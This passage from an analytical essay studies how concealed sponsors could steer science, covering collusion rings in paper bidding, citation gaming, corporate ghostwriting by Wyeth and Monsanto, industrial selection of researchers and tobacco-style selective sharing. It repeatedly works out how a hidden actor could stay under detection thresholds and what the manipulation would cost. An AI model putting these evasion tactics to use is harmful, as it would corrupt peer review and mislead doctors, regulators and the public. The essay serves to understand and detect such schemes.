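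In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested whether conference organisers could find collusion rings from reviewers' bids alone. They added simulated colluders to two realistic sets of bids and ran several existing fraud-detection algorithms on them. When ten colluders bid on all of one another's papers, no algorithm returned a group that overlapped with the true ring by more than 31%. In one dataset, colluders could get themselves assigned to review up to 30% of the other members' papers without being detected.

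Colluding reviewers are hard to tell from honest specialists, just as a citation cartel is hard to tell from a school of thought. Honest specialists in a small subject also bid on one another's papers, because those are the papers they know how to judge. Jecmen and colleagues suggest adding other information, such as how closely each paper matches a reviewer's own writing. That would help against colluders who bid outside their expertise, but not against a ring of specialists bidding within their own subject.

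### Limiting rings without finding them

Organisers can also make collusion less rewarding without identifying the colluders. Conferences normally score how well each reviewer suits each paper and choose the assignment with the highest total score. A colluder who bids strongly on a friend's paper can therefore be fairly confident of getting it. In *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (2020), Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues proposed limiting the probability that any reviewer receives any particular paper. Their algorithm finds the best set of probabilities within those limits, then uses them to draw a random assignment.

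On data from past conferences, limiting a reviewer's chance of being assigned any given paper to 50% still allowed assignments with more than 90% of the best possible total score. So organisers can halve a colluder's chance of getting the paper they want with only a modest loss of expertise.

The limit works less well against an actor with many reviewers. If three proxies each have a 50% chance of receiving a paper and the draws are independent, the chance that at least one gets it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. A proxy who wants to help method A can also use any submission about A. Jecmen and colleagues also considered limits on pairs of reviewers, which are computationally hard to apply in general but practical in some cases, such as keeping two people from the same institution off one paper. A hidden actor could avoid that rule by choosing proxies from different institutions.

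Another approach prevents reviewers from trading favours within a conference. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021) looks for ways to assign papers to reviewers without creating review cycles. In a cycle, each person reviews a paper by the next, and the last reviews a paper by the first. Avoiding cycles can be difficult when few people are qualified to review each paper. But in some realistic settings an assignment without short cycles always exists, and the paper gives a fast method that produces very good assignments in practice.

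Avoiding cycles in reviewer assignments stops people who expect a favour in return at the same conference, but a hidden actor can reward its reviewers in some other way. Of the 20 proxies in the field of 10,000 researchers, ten could submit papers and the other ten could review them without creating a cycle.

### Groups with few links

In a school of thought, two people who have both written papers with the same colleague have often written one together as well. *Beyond genuine collaboration* notes that the co-authorship networks of paper mills' customers have unusually little of this clustering. These customers are mostly strangers to one another, so an investigator who looked only for tight groups would miss them.

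A hidden actor could avoid both extremes. Suppose each of the 20 proxies publishes one paper on method A with 40 references, two of them to other proxies' papers. Only 5% of each paper's references go to the group, far below the 15% threshold that CIDRE applies to journals. Spread over ten journals, the 40 citations would be hard to spot among thousands of others. No paper cites any proxy more than once, so each proxy has a *c*²-index of at most 1, like the vast majority of scientists. The proxies could even leave out these 40 citations, because honest researchers who favour A would cite their papers anyway.

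An actor in a hurry would run a greater risk of detection. It might need hundreds of citations from a few sources to make an unknown proxy eminent enough for an editorship within three years, and an investigator could find that pattern. But the pattern alone would not show whether the proxy had arranged the citations, or even knew about them. Ibrahim and colleagues knew that their 50 citations were for sale because the vendor had quoted them a price on WhatsApp.

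## Ghostwriting by companies under academics' names

A company can write a paper itself and ask a respected professor to sign it. Because the professor's name, post and reputation are genuine, the company doesn't have to invent a scientist, who would have no colleagues, or quickly gather hundreds of citations for a proxy, which may leave a detectable pattern.

### Ghosts, guests and medical writers

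A ghost author does a substantial part of the work on a paper, such as writing the first draft, but is not listed as an author. A guest author is listed as one without having done enough to deserve it. A disclosed medical writer is a professional whose help the paper credits. Many honest researchers use one because they are short of time or find it hard to write in English. *PLOS Medicine* allows this if the authors declare it, according to Winker in *Outing Wyeth and Their Hired Ghosts*.

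Under the ICMJE criteria, writing a manuscript is not enough to make someone an author. AJE's *Publication ethics* explains that an author must also have worked on the study's design or data, approved the final draft and accepted responsibility for the whole paper. A company employee who drafts a paper but never approves the final version does not qualify as an author, so the company can argue for leaving the employee's name off.

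In the drug industry, ghostwriting is often part of publication planning. A company decides which articles and conference posters would best establish its marketing messages, then arranges for people to write, sign and publish them. Any organisation that runs large trials has to plan its publications, so a plan alone is not a sign of deception. *Publication Ethics and the Ghost Management of Medical Publication* uses the term "ghost management" when a company controls or shapes several crucial steps from research to publication, which can happen even if the named author writes every word.

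### How Wyeth produced its papers

The drug company Wyeth sold two hormone treatments for the menopause: Premarin, which contains oestrogens, and Prempro, which adds a second hormone, a progestin. Many doctors believed that hormone treatment also prevented heart disease. A 1998 trial found no such benefit in women who already had heart disease. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large trial in healthy women, found that the treatment did not prevent heart disease and raised the risk of breast cancer and stroke, though it reduced fractures.

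More than 14,000 people brought claims against Wyeth over breast cancer, and the litigation made some 1,500 documents public. Fugh-Berman (2010), in *The Haunting of Medical Journals*, used them to reconstruct how Wyeth worked with DesignWrite, a company it hired to plan and write articles. (She had been a paid expert witness in the litigation.) The usual order was:

1. DesignWrite wrote a first draft and sent it to Wyeth.
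2. DesignWrite added Wyeth's comments and sent the approved second draft to the academic who was to sign it.
3. DesignWrite worked the academic's comments, if there were any, into a third draft.
4. DesignWrite helped submit the paper to a journal.

DesignWrite charged $25,000 for each of four reports on trials of low-dose Prempro. It charged $20,000 for each review article and later raised the price to $25,000. Wyeth assigned it 20 review articles in 1997. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that anyone paid the academics for signing. Between 1997 and 2003, DesignWrite produced more than 50 peer-reviewed publications and more than 50 abstracts and posters on the Premarin family of drugs. In 2002, Wyeth's management wanted more favourable publications and asked for at least one study a month.

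At these prices, one paper for each of the 20 proxies in the field of 10,000 researchers would cost an actor $400,000 to $500,000. Wyeth spent about $413,000 on a single expert meeting and the journal supplement and doctors' course based on it. The supplement went to 128,000 physicians. It acknowledged an "unrestricted educational grant" from Wyeth but did not mention DesignWrite, the contractor that had drafted the articles, or the comments Wyeth's marketing staff had made on them.

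### Raising doubts without inventing data

Fugh-Berman compared the planning documents with the published articles and found five main themes.

| Theme | Example from a published article |
|---|---|
| The breast cancer risk is uncertain | The data give no definitive evidence that hormone therapy increases breast cancer (1998) |
| Hormones may have further uses | Women should start hormones soon after menopause to help prevent Alzheimer's disease (2002) |
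| Hormones protect the heart | Observational studies agree remarkably well that oestrogen protects the heart (2000) |
| Competing products are doubtful | Generic oestrogens may not be equivalent to Premarin (2001) |
| Low doses are attractive | Lower doses may ease patients' worries about cancer (2001) |

Most of these articles were reviews or commentaries, so they needed no new data. One planning document advised the team to "Identify data gaps" and "Fill the gap with review papers". Even when no trial had shown that hormones prevented a disease, a review could make the idea seem promising.

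Notes from a planning meeting in 2000 list the gynaecologist John Eden as the suggested author of a paper questioning whether progestins cause breast cancer. The ghostwriter's instructions were to give reasons why they might not. The article appeared in 2003 and described the epidemiological studies as inconsistent. Many earlier studies had disagreed with one another, so a reviewer who checked that claim could have found support for it. But Fugh-Berman says that some of the ghostwritten articles falsely implied that breast cancers linked to hormone therapy were less aggressive than others.

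Wyeth's messages also changed with its products. The company wanted to discourage use of raloxifene, a rival osteoporosis drug, so a 1999 article signed by an academic named Curtis called for better evaluation of the risks and benefits of raloxifene's class of drugs. But Wyeth was developing its own drug of that class, so the planners decided to suggest that future ones might be better. A 2001 article, also signed by Curtis, was enthusiastic about the next generation. A reader of both articles would have seen nothing odd in a scientist being cautious about the first drugs in a class and hopeful about later ones.

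Companies can also mislead by leaving out real data. In 2003 DesignWrite told a Wyeth physician that the marketing team wanted the metabolic results kept out of the main paper on another hormone combination. The team could not have used the paper for promotion if it had included those results.

Fugh-Berman thinks the articles "almost certainly" helped lead millions of women to use the treatment without a medical need for it. The documents are good evidence of what Wyeth planned and published, but they cannot show how many prescriptions resulted from the articles. Winker, an editor at *PLOS Medicine*, recalls that the steady stream of favourable papers seemed to indicate a consensus, and that she had strongly encouraged her mother to take hormones. Doctors who saw dozens of different names on those papers had no way to know that one company had planned many of them.

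### The glyphosate review

In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of the weedkiller Roundup and its active ingredient, glyphosate. The authors were Gary Williams, a pathologist at New York Medical College, and the toxicologists Robert Kroes and Ian Munro. They concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans under present and expected conditions of use. In the acknowledgements they thanked scientists at Monsanto, which made Roundup, for "significant contributions".

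In an internal email made public through a lawsuit in 2017, a Monsanto employee proposed saving money on a new paper by having Monsanto write it. Outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak", as they had for a 2000 review of glyphosate's safety, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025).

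The journal took no action until July 2025, when Alexander Kaurov, at Victoria University of Wellington, and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, asked it to retract the review. Martin van den Berg, the journal's co-editor-in-chief, told Retraction Watch that no one had complained to him directly before. But critics had written to the publisher, Elsevier, in 2002 about conflicts of interest at the journal, including specific worries about Monsanto, according to AFP's *Ghostwriters, polo shirts, and the fall of a landmark pesticide study* (2025).

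Van den Berg retracted the review in November 2025, mainly because Monsanto employees had apparently helped to write it without being listed as authors. He also objected that the review relied on Monsanto's unpublished studies to rule out cancer when other studies existed. According to the notice, which Marion Nestle (2026) quotes on her food policy blog, the authors may also have received undisclosed payments from Monsanto. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, says the acknowledgements properly described Monsanto's involvement.

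Two analyses of Monsanto's documents differ on how much ghostwriting the documents show. *The Monsanto Papers (2018)* draws on 141 documents and describes ghostwriting in toxicology journals and the lay media, and interference in peer review. *The "Monsanto papers" and the nature of ghostwriting and related practices (2023)* covers three review articles and a five-article supplement. It finds clear evidence in only two cases that people other than the listed authors had drafted the manuscript, and no evidence that any of the outside authors didn't deserve authorship. Monsanto more often controlled the content in subtler ways, while the bylines and acknowledgements understated its role.

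### Citations after the exposure

Other papers had cited the review 614 times when it was retracted, according to Clarivate's Web of Science, though some other counts exceed 1,200. Kaurov and Oreskes, who summarise their study in Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate*, found that the review ranked in the top 0.1% of the academic literature on glyphosate by citations. The vast majority of papers citing it do not mention its questionable origins, and public health agencies kept citing it without caveats after 2017. In Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, Kaurov gives the example of New Zealand guidelines from 2024, which cited the review as evidence of glyphosate's low acute toxicity.

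Kaurov and Oreskes also looked at the editing history of Wikipedia's articles on the weedkiller. Several editors tried to note that the review was ghostwritten, but higher-level editors kept removing the notes. Editors defended using the review by saying that a peer-reviewed journal had published it and never retracted it. The journal's inaction therefore helped preserve the review's reputation, although van den Berg says he had not heard about the problem.

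Citations do not show how much the review affected decisions. Melanie Kah, an environmental scientist at the University of Auckland, told the Science Media Centre that regulators examine the evidence in detail and that a 25-year-old review probably has little effect on current decisions. Ian Shaw, a toxicologist at the University of Canterbury, disagrees about its past effect, pointing out that a 2016 review for New Zealand's environmental regulator cited the paper and came to a similar conclusion. But the 2016 reviewer might have reached that conclusion without it.

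In 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis began investigating two more papers, a 2013 article by Larry Kier and David Kirkland and a 2015 article led by Helmut Greim. Both appeared in *Critical Reviews in Toxicology* and were favourable to glyphosate. Monsanto's email had mentioned all three men as people who could put their names on the new paper it was considering, but the email does not show who wrote the 2013 and 2015 articles. Kirkland says that he and Kier wrote theirs, and a co-author of Greim's stands by that article's integrity, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). Bayer calls the allegations "absurd" and notes that the 2015 article openly listed a Monsanto employee as a co-author.

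SEJ's *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a “Ghost Writer”* (2026) summarises a report in the magazine Mother Jones, which obtained a government memo about a 2013 paper, apparently Kier and Kirkland's. According to the magazine, the US Environmental Protection Agency has known for nearly a decade that Monsanto ghostwrote the paper, but did not tell the public and continued to rely on it.

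### Whether the journal should have retracted the review

Sixty-six researchers, mostly toxicologists, want the journal to reverse the retraction. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, object that van den Berg identified no scientific flaw in the review. They say the review left out other companies' studies because Monsanto had no right to share them, and that its authors disclosed this. Later reviewers who had access to those studies reached similar conclusions. New York Medical College looked into the allegations in 2017 and found no evidence that Williams had broken its ghostwriting policy.

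The editorial, published in *EXCLI Journal*, also has weaknesses. Its leading example of later confirmation is Greim's 2015 article, which had a Monsanto co-author and is now under investigation. Greim is one of the 66, and so is the current editor-in-chief of the journal that published his article. Ten of the 66 disclose relevant work or legal involvement. Borgert and colleagues point out that the Rockefeller Family Fund, which they link to campaigns against industry, paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's study. Van den Berg has refused to reverse the retraction.

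Even Christopher Borgert, who organised the editorial, does not rule out that Monsanto wrote much of the review. In Undark's *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026), he says he would expect its employees to have given the authors written summaries of the studies. If the email describes what happened, he adds, the employees "probably should have been authors". He does not consider this ghostwriting, because the acknowledgements named the employees. Matheson argues in *Attribution, advocacy, disposable authors, corporate ghosts and cultural assimilation* that such a disclosure can still mislead when it is in small print, because readers form their impression from what is prominent.

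Concealed authorship does not make a conclusion false. Oliver Jones, a chemist at RMIT University in Melbourne, made this point to the Science Media Centre and added that regulators in many countries have found glyphosate safe at the doses people encounter. The retraction cannot settle those regulators' disagreement about the hazard with the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015.

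But concealment affects how much a favourable review should persuade someone. Suppose a reader thinks a product is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Independent experts would call it safe 90% of the time if it were safe and 30% if it were not. After a favourable review, the reader should be 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 75% confident that it is safe. Now suppose the manufacturer controls the review and would publish a favourable one 95% of the time if the product were safe and 90% if it were not. The same review should then raise the reader's confidence only to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.9), or about 51%.

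Someone who examines the underlying studies can avoid this mistake. The European Food Safety Authority took that position in 2017, concluding that ghostwriting of the 2000 review would not have changed its own assessment and that its staff had understood Monsanto's role. But most readers use a review article to avoid having to examine the studies themselves.

### How common ghost authorship is

Nobody knows how common company ghostwriting is. A *JAMA* survey covering more than 800 articles published in 1996 found ghost authors, honorary (guest) authors or both on 29% of them. A later survey found 21%, according to Investigative Reporting Workshop's *What's in a name?*. Counting only ghost authors, a *BMJ* survey cited by AJE put the figure at about a tenth of papers published in six medical journals in 2008. Researchers writing in The Conversation report that 12% of the Australian physicians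 they surveyed had taken part in research for which a ghostwriter wrote the first draft.

These numbers could underestimate ghost authorship, because people may not admit to signing someone else's work. But they also include cases that involve no company, such as a department head who adds their name to a junior colleague's paper or a student whose name is left off. They don't measure how much of the literature hidden sponsors control.

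Company records show that other drug companies besides Wyeth used ghostwriters. Fugh-Berman lists documented ghostwriting for several other drugs, including the antidepressants Paxil and Zoloft and the painkiller Vioxx. On its website, DesignWrite claimed 500 clinical papers for its clients in 12 years, but it did not say how many it had ghostwritten. John Ioannidis, who studies research practices at Stanford University, told AFP that he is sure there are many ghostwritten papers, but that they are very hard to find outside litigation.

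### Why peer review did not reveal the companies

A reviewer of one of these papers saw a real name, good credentials and competent prose. If the editor had contacted the author's university, it would have confirmed that the author worked there. The review articles contained no cell images that could have been duplicated, and their authors did not need invented referees or purchased citations.

Reviewers noticed some of the bias. One asked for a change to a sentence about the lack of a definitive causal link between oestrogen treatment and breast cancer. DesignWrite's staff wrote back, defending the sentence as well documented and saying that this was not the place to criticise the methods of published studies. A reviewer would naturally have thought they were disagreeing with a fellow academic, but the reply came from a contractor of the drug's manufacturer.

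Questioning the named authors would have helped only in some cases. Some simply approved what DesignWrite sent them, but others were demanding. The psychologist Sandra Leiblum found many factual errors and too much emphasis on hormones in an outline, and she agreed to be an author only after DesignWrite had made her changes. Another academic tried unsuccessfully to credit the ghostwriter as a co-author. Both could presumably have discussed their papers competently with an editor. Wyeth generally accepted authors' revisions as long as they kept the marketing messages, so an author could feel in control of a paper and still deliver the company's message.

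Editors had little reason to investigate ghostwriting. Drug companies advertise in some medical journals and buy reprints of articles that suit them, as the Investigative Reporting Workshop notes. A sponsor can also choose a sympathetic journal. Kaurov and Oreskes cite an analysis of papers on tobacco or nicotine that *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published between January 2013 and June 2015. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 96% of them, and none reached a negative conclusion. The journal has since changed editors and no longer considers work that tobacco companies support.

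Wyeth risked leaving one trace in the papers themselves. When asked in 1999 about reusing articles the company had already commissioned, Wyeth employee Gerald Burr advised giving new authors the ghostwriter's original draft, without the first academic's changes, and supplied five such drafts. Articles made this way might share enough wording for text-matching software to link them. The match would be evidence of a common source, but an editor would probably suspect the second academic of copying from the first.

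## Steering by choosing which honest researchers to fund

Ghostwriting leaves evidence because someone has to send the drafts to the academics who sign them. A company can avoid leaving this evidence by funding more work by researchers whose methods already tend to favour its product. These researchers write their own papers and believe what they write. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, call this industrial selection. Their main example is a group of heart drugs that turned out to kill patients.

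### How companies chose a measure of success

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats afterwards, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. In 1979 Bernard Lown, a cardiologist at Harvard, proposed that suppressing these irregular beats (arrhythmias) could save lives. But he warned that the available drugs sometimes made arrhythmias worse, and he thought the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. His group treated only high-risk patients and judged a drug by whether those patients survived.

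Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more hopeful about the drugs. They judged a drug by whether it suppressed the extra beats, which a study could show within days or weeks. Counting deaths took years and cost far more.

Drug companies chose to work with Morganroth and Winkle. When manufacturers organised a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate the drugs, they had Morganroth chair it. One speaker called it "unreasonably expensive" to measure whether a drug prevented deaths. Another argued that Lown's system for grading patients was unsuitable for research. Researchers with other views attended, but the organisers did not give them speaking slots.

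In the early 1980s the companies kept paying for studies that counted extra heartbeats, and this count slowly became the standard measure, even among researchers without industry money. After Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who still favoured the drugs kept their funding and published many papers. Like Morganroth, they wrote textbooks, organised symposia and sat on FDA advisory panels.

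Morganroth recommended much the same methods in 1986 as he had in 1978, before he worked with industry. If a colleague had asked whether industry money had changed his mind, he could truthfully have said no.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) finally tested whether the drugs saved lives. It enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour. According to the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the investigators randomised only patients whose extra beats one of the drugs could suppress, so by the standard measure the treatment worked in all of them. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), as NEJM Journal Watch reports. The investigators stopped both drugs in 1989 and later stopped a third, moricizine.

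Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands. The trial covered only people who had recently had a heart attack, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* warns against applying the result to other heart conditions.

The history cannot prove that company money created the consensus, because a quick, cheap measure would have appealed to researchers on small budgets anyway. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* contrasts Holman's account with the standard one, which leaves out the funders and holds that doctors trusted a theory about how the heart works when they should have waited for a trial. Both explanations may be partly right. But people who studied this disaster closely could explain it without the companies, even though the companies had not hidden their involvement.

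### Holman and Bruner's model

To see what money could do by itself, Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 researchers who choose between giving patients a drug and giving them nothing. They adapted a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. On average, 50% of patients recover without the drug and 45% with it, so the drug does harm. The simulation works like this:

1. Each researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials a round, using whichever option they currently believe is better.
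2. Each researcher's methods produce their own success rates for the two options, scattered around 50% and 45%. Someone who counts suppressed heartbeats as success will record a higher rate for the drug than someone who counts survivors.
3. Researchers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, using their own results and those of colleagues they are in contact with.
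4. The company funds everyone whose methods give the drug a success rate more than three percentage points above its true average, so above 48%. The money pays for 20 extra trials a round in one version and 100 in another.
5. In each round there is a 2% chance that one researcher leaves. A newcomer arrives with random beliefs but learns the methods of an existing researcher.

The chance that a newcomer learns from a particular researcher is

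that researcher's output ÷ the total output of all possible teachers

Suppose all 20 researchers run 75 trials a round, and five of them have methods that the company likes. These five produce 375 of the 1,500 trials, so (ignoring the person who has just left) the next newcomer has a 25% chance of learning from one of them. If the company pays each of the five for 100 more trials, they produce 875 of 2,000, and the chance rises to 43.75%. Suppose the newcomer learns from one of the five, replaces one of the other 15 and also runs 75 trials. The company will fund this person too, and the chance for the next newcomer rises to 50%.

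The funded researchers also produce more of the evidence that everyone else learns from. In the simulations, even small grants made the community significantly less likely to settle on the better option, and larger grants reduced that likelihood further. The simulated researchers' choices do not depend on who funds them, so a desire to please a sponsor cannot explain the effect.

The company depends on researchers using different methods, because if they all used the same ones, it would have nobody to fund. If the success rates they find for the drug have a standard deviation of three percentage points, about 16% of them, or three out of 20, will find a rate above the 48% threshold.

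Moderate differences in method also led many simulated communities to settle wrongly and unanimously on the drug when nobody received industry money. An investigator who found a whole field using the wrong treatment therefore could not conclude from that alone that a funder was responsible.

The funder also has to reach a large part of the field. In the earlier example of a field of 10,000 researchers, suppose the hidden actor funds 20 honest people who favour method A, and the grants let each run 175 trials while everyone else still runs 75. The chance that one of the 20 trains the next newcomer rises from 0.2% to only about 0.47%. In a speciality of 100 people, the same grants would raise it from 20% to 37%. An actor with a limited budget would therefore do better to take over one speciality at a time, or to fund people likely to win positions like Morganroth's.

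### When public money follows company money

Holman and Bruner tested whether independent public grants would dilute the company's influence by adding a public agency that funds researchers who run more than 75 trials a round. Under a merit-based policy, the agency counts all of a researcher's trials, including those the company paid for. A researcher who runs 60 trials unaided and 20 with company money therefore qualifies, but one who runs 70 unaided does not.

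This policy made the community less reliable, because the agency gave a disproportionate share of the extra money to researchers whose methods favoured the drug. A selective policy, which ignored the trials the company had paid for, made the community significantly more reliable.

Some evidence suggests that the same thing happens outside simulations. Many of the industry-funded researchers in the heart drug case also had grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Holman's *What, Me Worry?* cites a study in which moderate work with industry improved academics' reputations and helped them win public grants. Heavy involvement harmed their reputations because colleagues began to see them as industry scientists. The study does not show that the extra public money biased anyone's conclusions.

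An agency can use the selective policy only if it knows who has company money. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, point out that Holman and Bruner assume the agency has this information, whereas real declarations of financial interests are seriously flawed. A hidden actor would make the agency's position worse, because the agency would see a productive scientist with a grant from a respectable foundation and would probably count the grant in the scientist's favour.

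### A funder that has to learn whom to fund

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto also object that the company in Holman and Bruner's model knows every researcher's bias from the start, which no real funder could. They therefore simulated a company that starts without this knowledge and learns from results.

Their model has 100 scientists and runs for 400 rounds. On average a scientist reaches the correct conclusion 55% of the time, but individuals vary. The company keeps an estimate of how much it gains by funding each scientist, and another for not funding them. It revises these with Q-learning, a common method for programs that learn by trial and error:

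new estimate = old estimate + α × (latest reward + γ × best estimate for the next choice − old estimate)

Here α is 1.05 and γ is 0.5. Because α is so close to 1, the old estimate almost cancels out, so the company judges scientists mainly by their latest result. It also makes half its choices at random, which stops it from committing too early to a scientist who was merely lucky.

Even this rather forgetful company often prevented the scientists from agreeing on the truth. When their methods differed enough, it moved them to the opposite conclusion. In the 400-round runs where the only funder chose scientists at random, every scientist ended up believing the correct hypothesis. When both funders were active, the company could still win, but only if the scientists' methods differed more.

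The company-only version is harsher than any real field, because scientists without funding do no research and the company can afford to fund everybody. But the model makes the company's task too hard in one respect, because a real funder can read a scientist's published papers before awarding the first grant. A funder would have learned from Morganroth's 1978 paper how he measured success.

### What it costs to change a researcher's topic

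Funders could instead pay researchers to take up a new topic. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) measured how scientists responded when the NIH offered money for research on particular subjects. He found that persuading them to move even to slightly different topics takes substantial funding.

According to the abstract of Myers's earlier working paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a funder had to offer four times as much money, or about an extra $1 million a year, to move a scientist by one standard deviation. Myers describes this as a qualitatively small difference. At that price, moving 20 researchers that far would cost a hidden actor about $20 million a year.

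The similarity between a call for proposals and a scientist's past work mattered far more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Finding researchers who already work on the right subject is therefore much cheaper than redirecting others. It also attracts less attention, because nobody abruptly changes topic after receiving a grant.

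These figures describe established scientists who had spent years on a subject. Students have less to lose by changing topic, and in Holman and Bruner's model newcomers are the ones who change the community's methods. A funder might therefore do well to fund doctoral places with supervisors it likes. Myers also found that targeted grants may attract more productive scientists, whose productivity could more than make up for the grants' extra cost.

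### The tobacco strategy

Tobacco companies paid for research on causes of lung cancer other than smoking. One recipient was Wilhelm Hueper of the US National Cancer Institute, who had shown convincingly that asbestos causes the disease. His work was useful to the companies whether or not he said anything about cigarettes, because it drew attention to a different cause.

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, call this industrial distraction and argue that technology companies do it too. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on labels and other nudges that discourage users from sharing false information. Such studies focus on users' behavior rather than the platform's design. These examples don't establish the companies' motives, because a company that sincerely wanted less misinformation might have supported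 the same studies.

The support for Hueper was part of a larger campaign. In 1953 researchers reported that mice painted with cigarette tar developed cancer. That December the heads of six American tobacco companies agreed to fight the evidence with their own research, and in 1954 they hired the geneticist C. C. Little to run the new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. The committee was supposed to study smoking and health, but it mainly found, funded and promoted research that cast doubt on the danger. In its first year it sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers.

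*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models two parts of this strategy. In selective sharing, a propagandist publicises independent studies that suit the industry. In biased production, the propagandist runs its own honest experiments but publishes only the favourable results.

In the model, scientists compare an established treatment that works 50% of the time with a new one that works slightly more often, say 55%. Policy makers do no research. They start out doubting the new treatment, and each listens to some of the scientists. The propagandist sees every result and shows all the policy makers only the ones where the new treatment did badly.

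A policy maker who is 25% confident in the new treatment gives it odds of 1 to 3. After each study, the odds change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (0.55 ÷ 0.45)^(successes − failures)

In a study of ten patients, successes outnumber failures by one on average. But about 26% of such studies have more failures than successes, by an average of three. If 20 scientists each test the new treatment on ten patients, the propagandist will have about five of these bad results to share, with a combined surplus of 16 failures. A policy maker who listens to ten of the scientists hears a surplus of ten successes, which the propagandist's results turn into a net surplus of six failures. This reduces the odds by about 70% in a typical round. A policy maker who listens to all 20 hears a net surplus of four successes, and the odds more than double.

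In the simulations, policy makers often became nearly certain that the new treatment was worse, while every scientist was more than 99% sure that it was better. Weatherall and colleagues left out the runs in which the scientists got it wrong, at most 10% of the total. The policy makers in my example hear some failures twice, once from a scientist and once from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this double counting, the propagandist was less effective but the pattern was similar.

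Larger studies give a propagandist fewer misleading results to use. About 13% of studies with 100 patients point the wrong way, compared with fewer than one in a thousand studies with 1,000 patients. A propagandist using biased production should therefore split its patients into the smallest possible studies. If it tests the new treatment on 1,000 people one at a time, it can publish about 450 failures and withhold about 550 successes. Selective sharing is often the better strategy, though, because other people pay for the research and its authors have no connection to the industry.

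This model is about what policy makers believe. The propagandist never communicates with the scientists, so the simulations cannot show that selective sharing would steer a research field. A hidden actor could combine selective sharing with industrial selection by first funding more work that suits its aims and then publicising the results.

Outsiders can also end up misinformed without a propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tried to be fair by reporting one result for each side. Policy makers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist reported everything.

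### How far the models resemble science

Industrial selection needs legitimate disagreement about methods, which is easy to find. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a study in which people stopped using a Meta platform before the 2020 US election. Votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6%, with a *p*-value of 0.015, which would normally count as statistically significant. After the researchers corrected for having tested many outcomes, the *p*-value rose to 0.076, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Yet Meta's own research on the benefits of its platform for well-being had used a threshold of 0.1. Correcting for many tests is good practice, and a looser threshold can be reasonable in exploratory work. A funder could therefore choose researchers by which of these practices they already follow, without asking anyone to break a rule.

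In Holman and Bruner's model, researchers keep the same methods for their whole careers, but Winkle changed his when he saw signs of danger. If many researchers respond to evidence this way, a company will keep losing researchers it has funded. But a method can also spread faster than in the model, because researchers also copy colleagues who did not train them. For example, cardiologists without industry money adopted the cheap measure once it was standard.

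The simulated researchers also take every result at face value, while real ones are more suspicious. More than 800 academics have signed a letter asking universities to ban fossil fuel funding for climate research, according to *When Is It Okay to Ban Research (Funding)*, and Princeton voted to dissociate itself from 90 fossil fuel companies. Researchers can also look for sponsor bias statistically. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto cite analyses of many clinical studies, which found that industry-sponsored studies favour the sponsor more often than independent ones do, even though their methods are at least as good. But analysts could make that comparison only because they knew which studies industry had sponsored. If a hidden actor paid through a foundation with a neutral name, its studies would be counted as independent even if every author declared the grant accurately.

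An investigator who suspected the foundation would need to know what the field would have studied without it. Holman quotes the philosopher Inmaculada de Melo-Martín, who doubts that "the epistemically correct research agenda" exists. Holman thinks some agendas are still plainly harmful, but recognising one takes expert knowledge of the subject. Counting publications will not reveal a harmful agenda, since researchers who work with industry tend to publish more.

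The models also leave out decisive trials, whose results everybody would accept whatever their usual methods. CAST was such a trial, because a cardiologist who had spent years counting heartbeats could not dismiss 63 deaths against 26. The record for *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* lists support from the US Public Health Service, and many industry-funded researchers took leading roles. Because they were honest, they helped show that the drugs they had favoured were dangerous.

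That correction came ten years after Lown's warning, in a field where researchers could count deaths. Researchers choosing between two statistical methods or two theories of memory may have no equally clear test. CAST also did not show how the companies had chosen whom to fund. Holman and Bruner take the story of Winkle's cancelled contracts from a book published in 1995, six years after the trial stopped the drugs.

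## How concealed sponsors were identified, and how sure one can be

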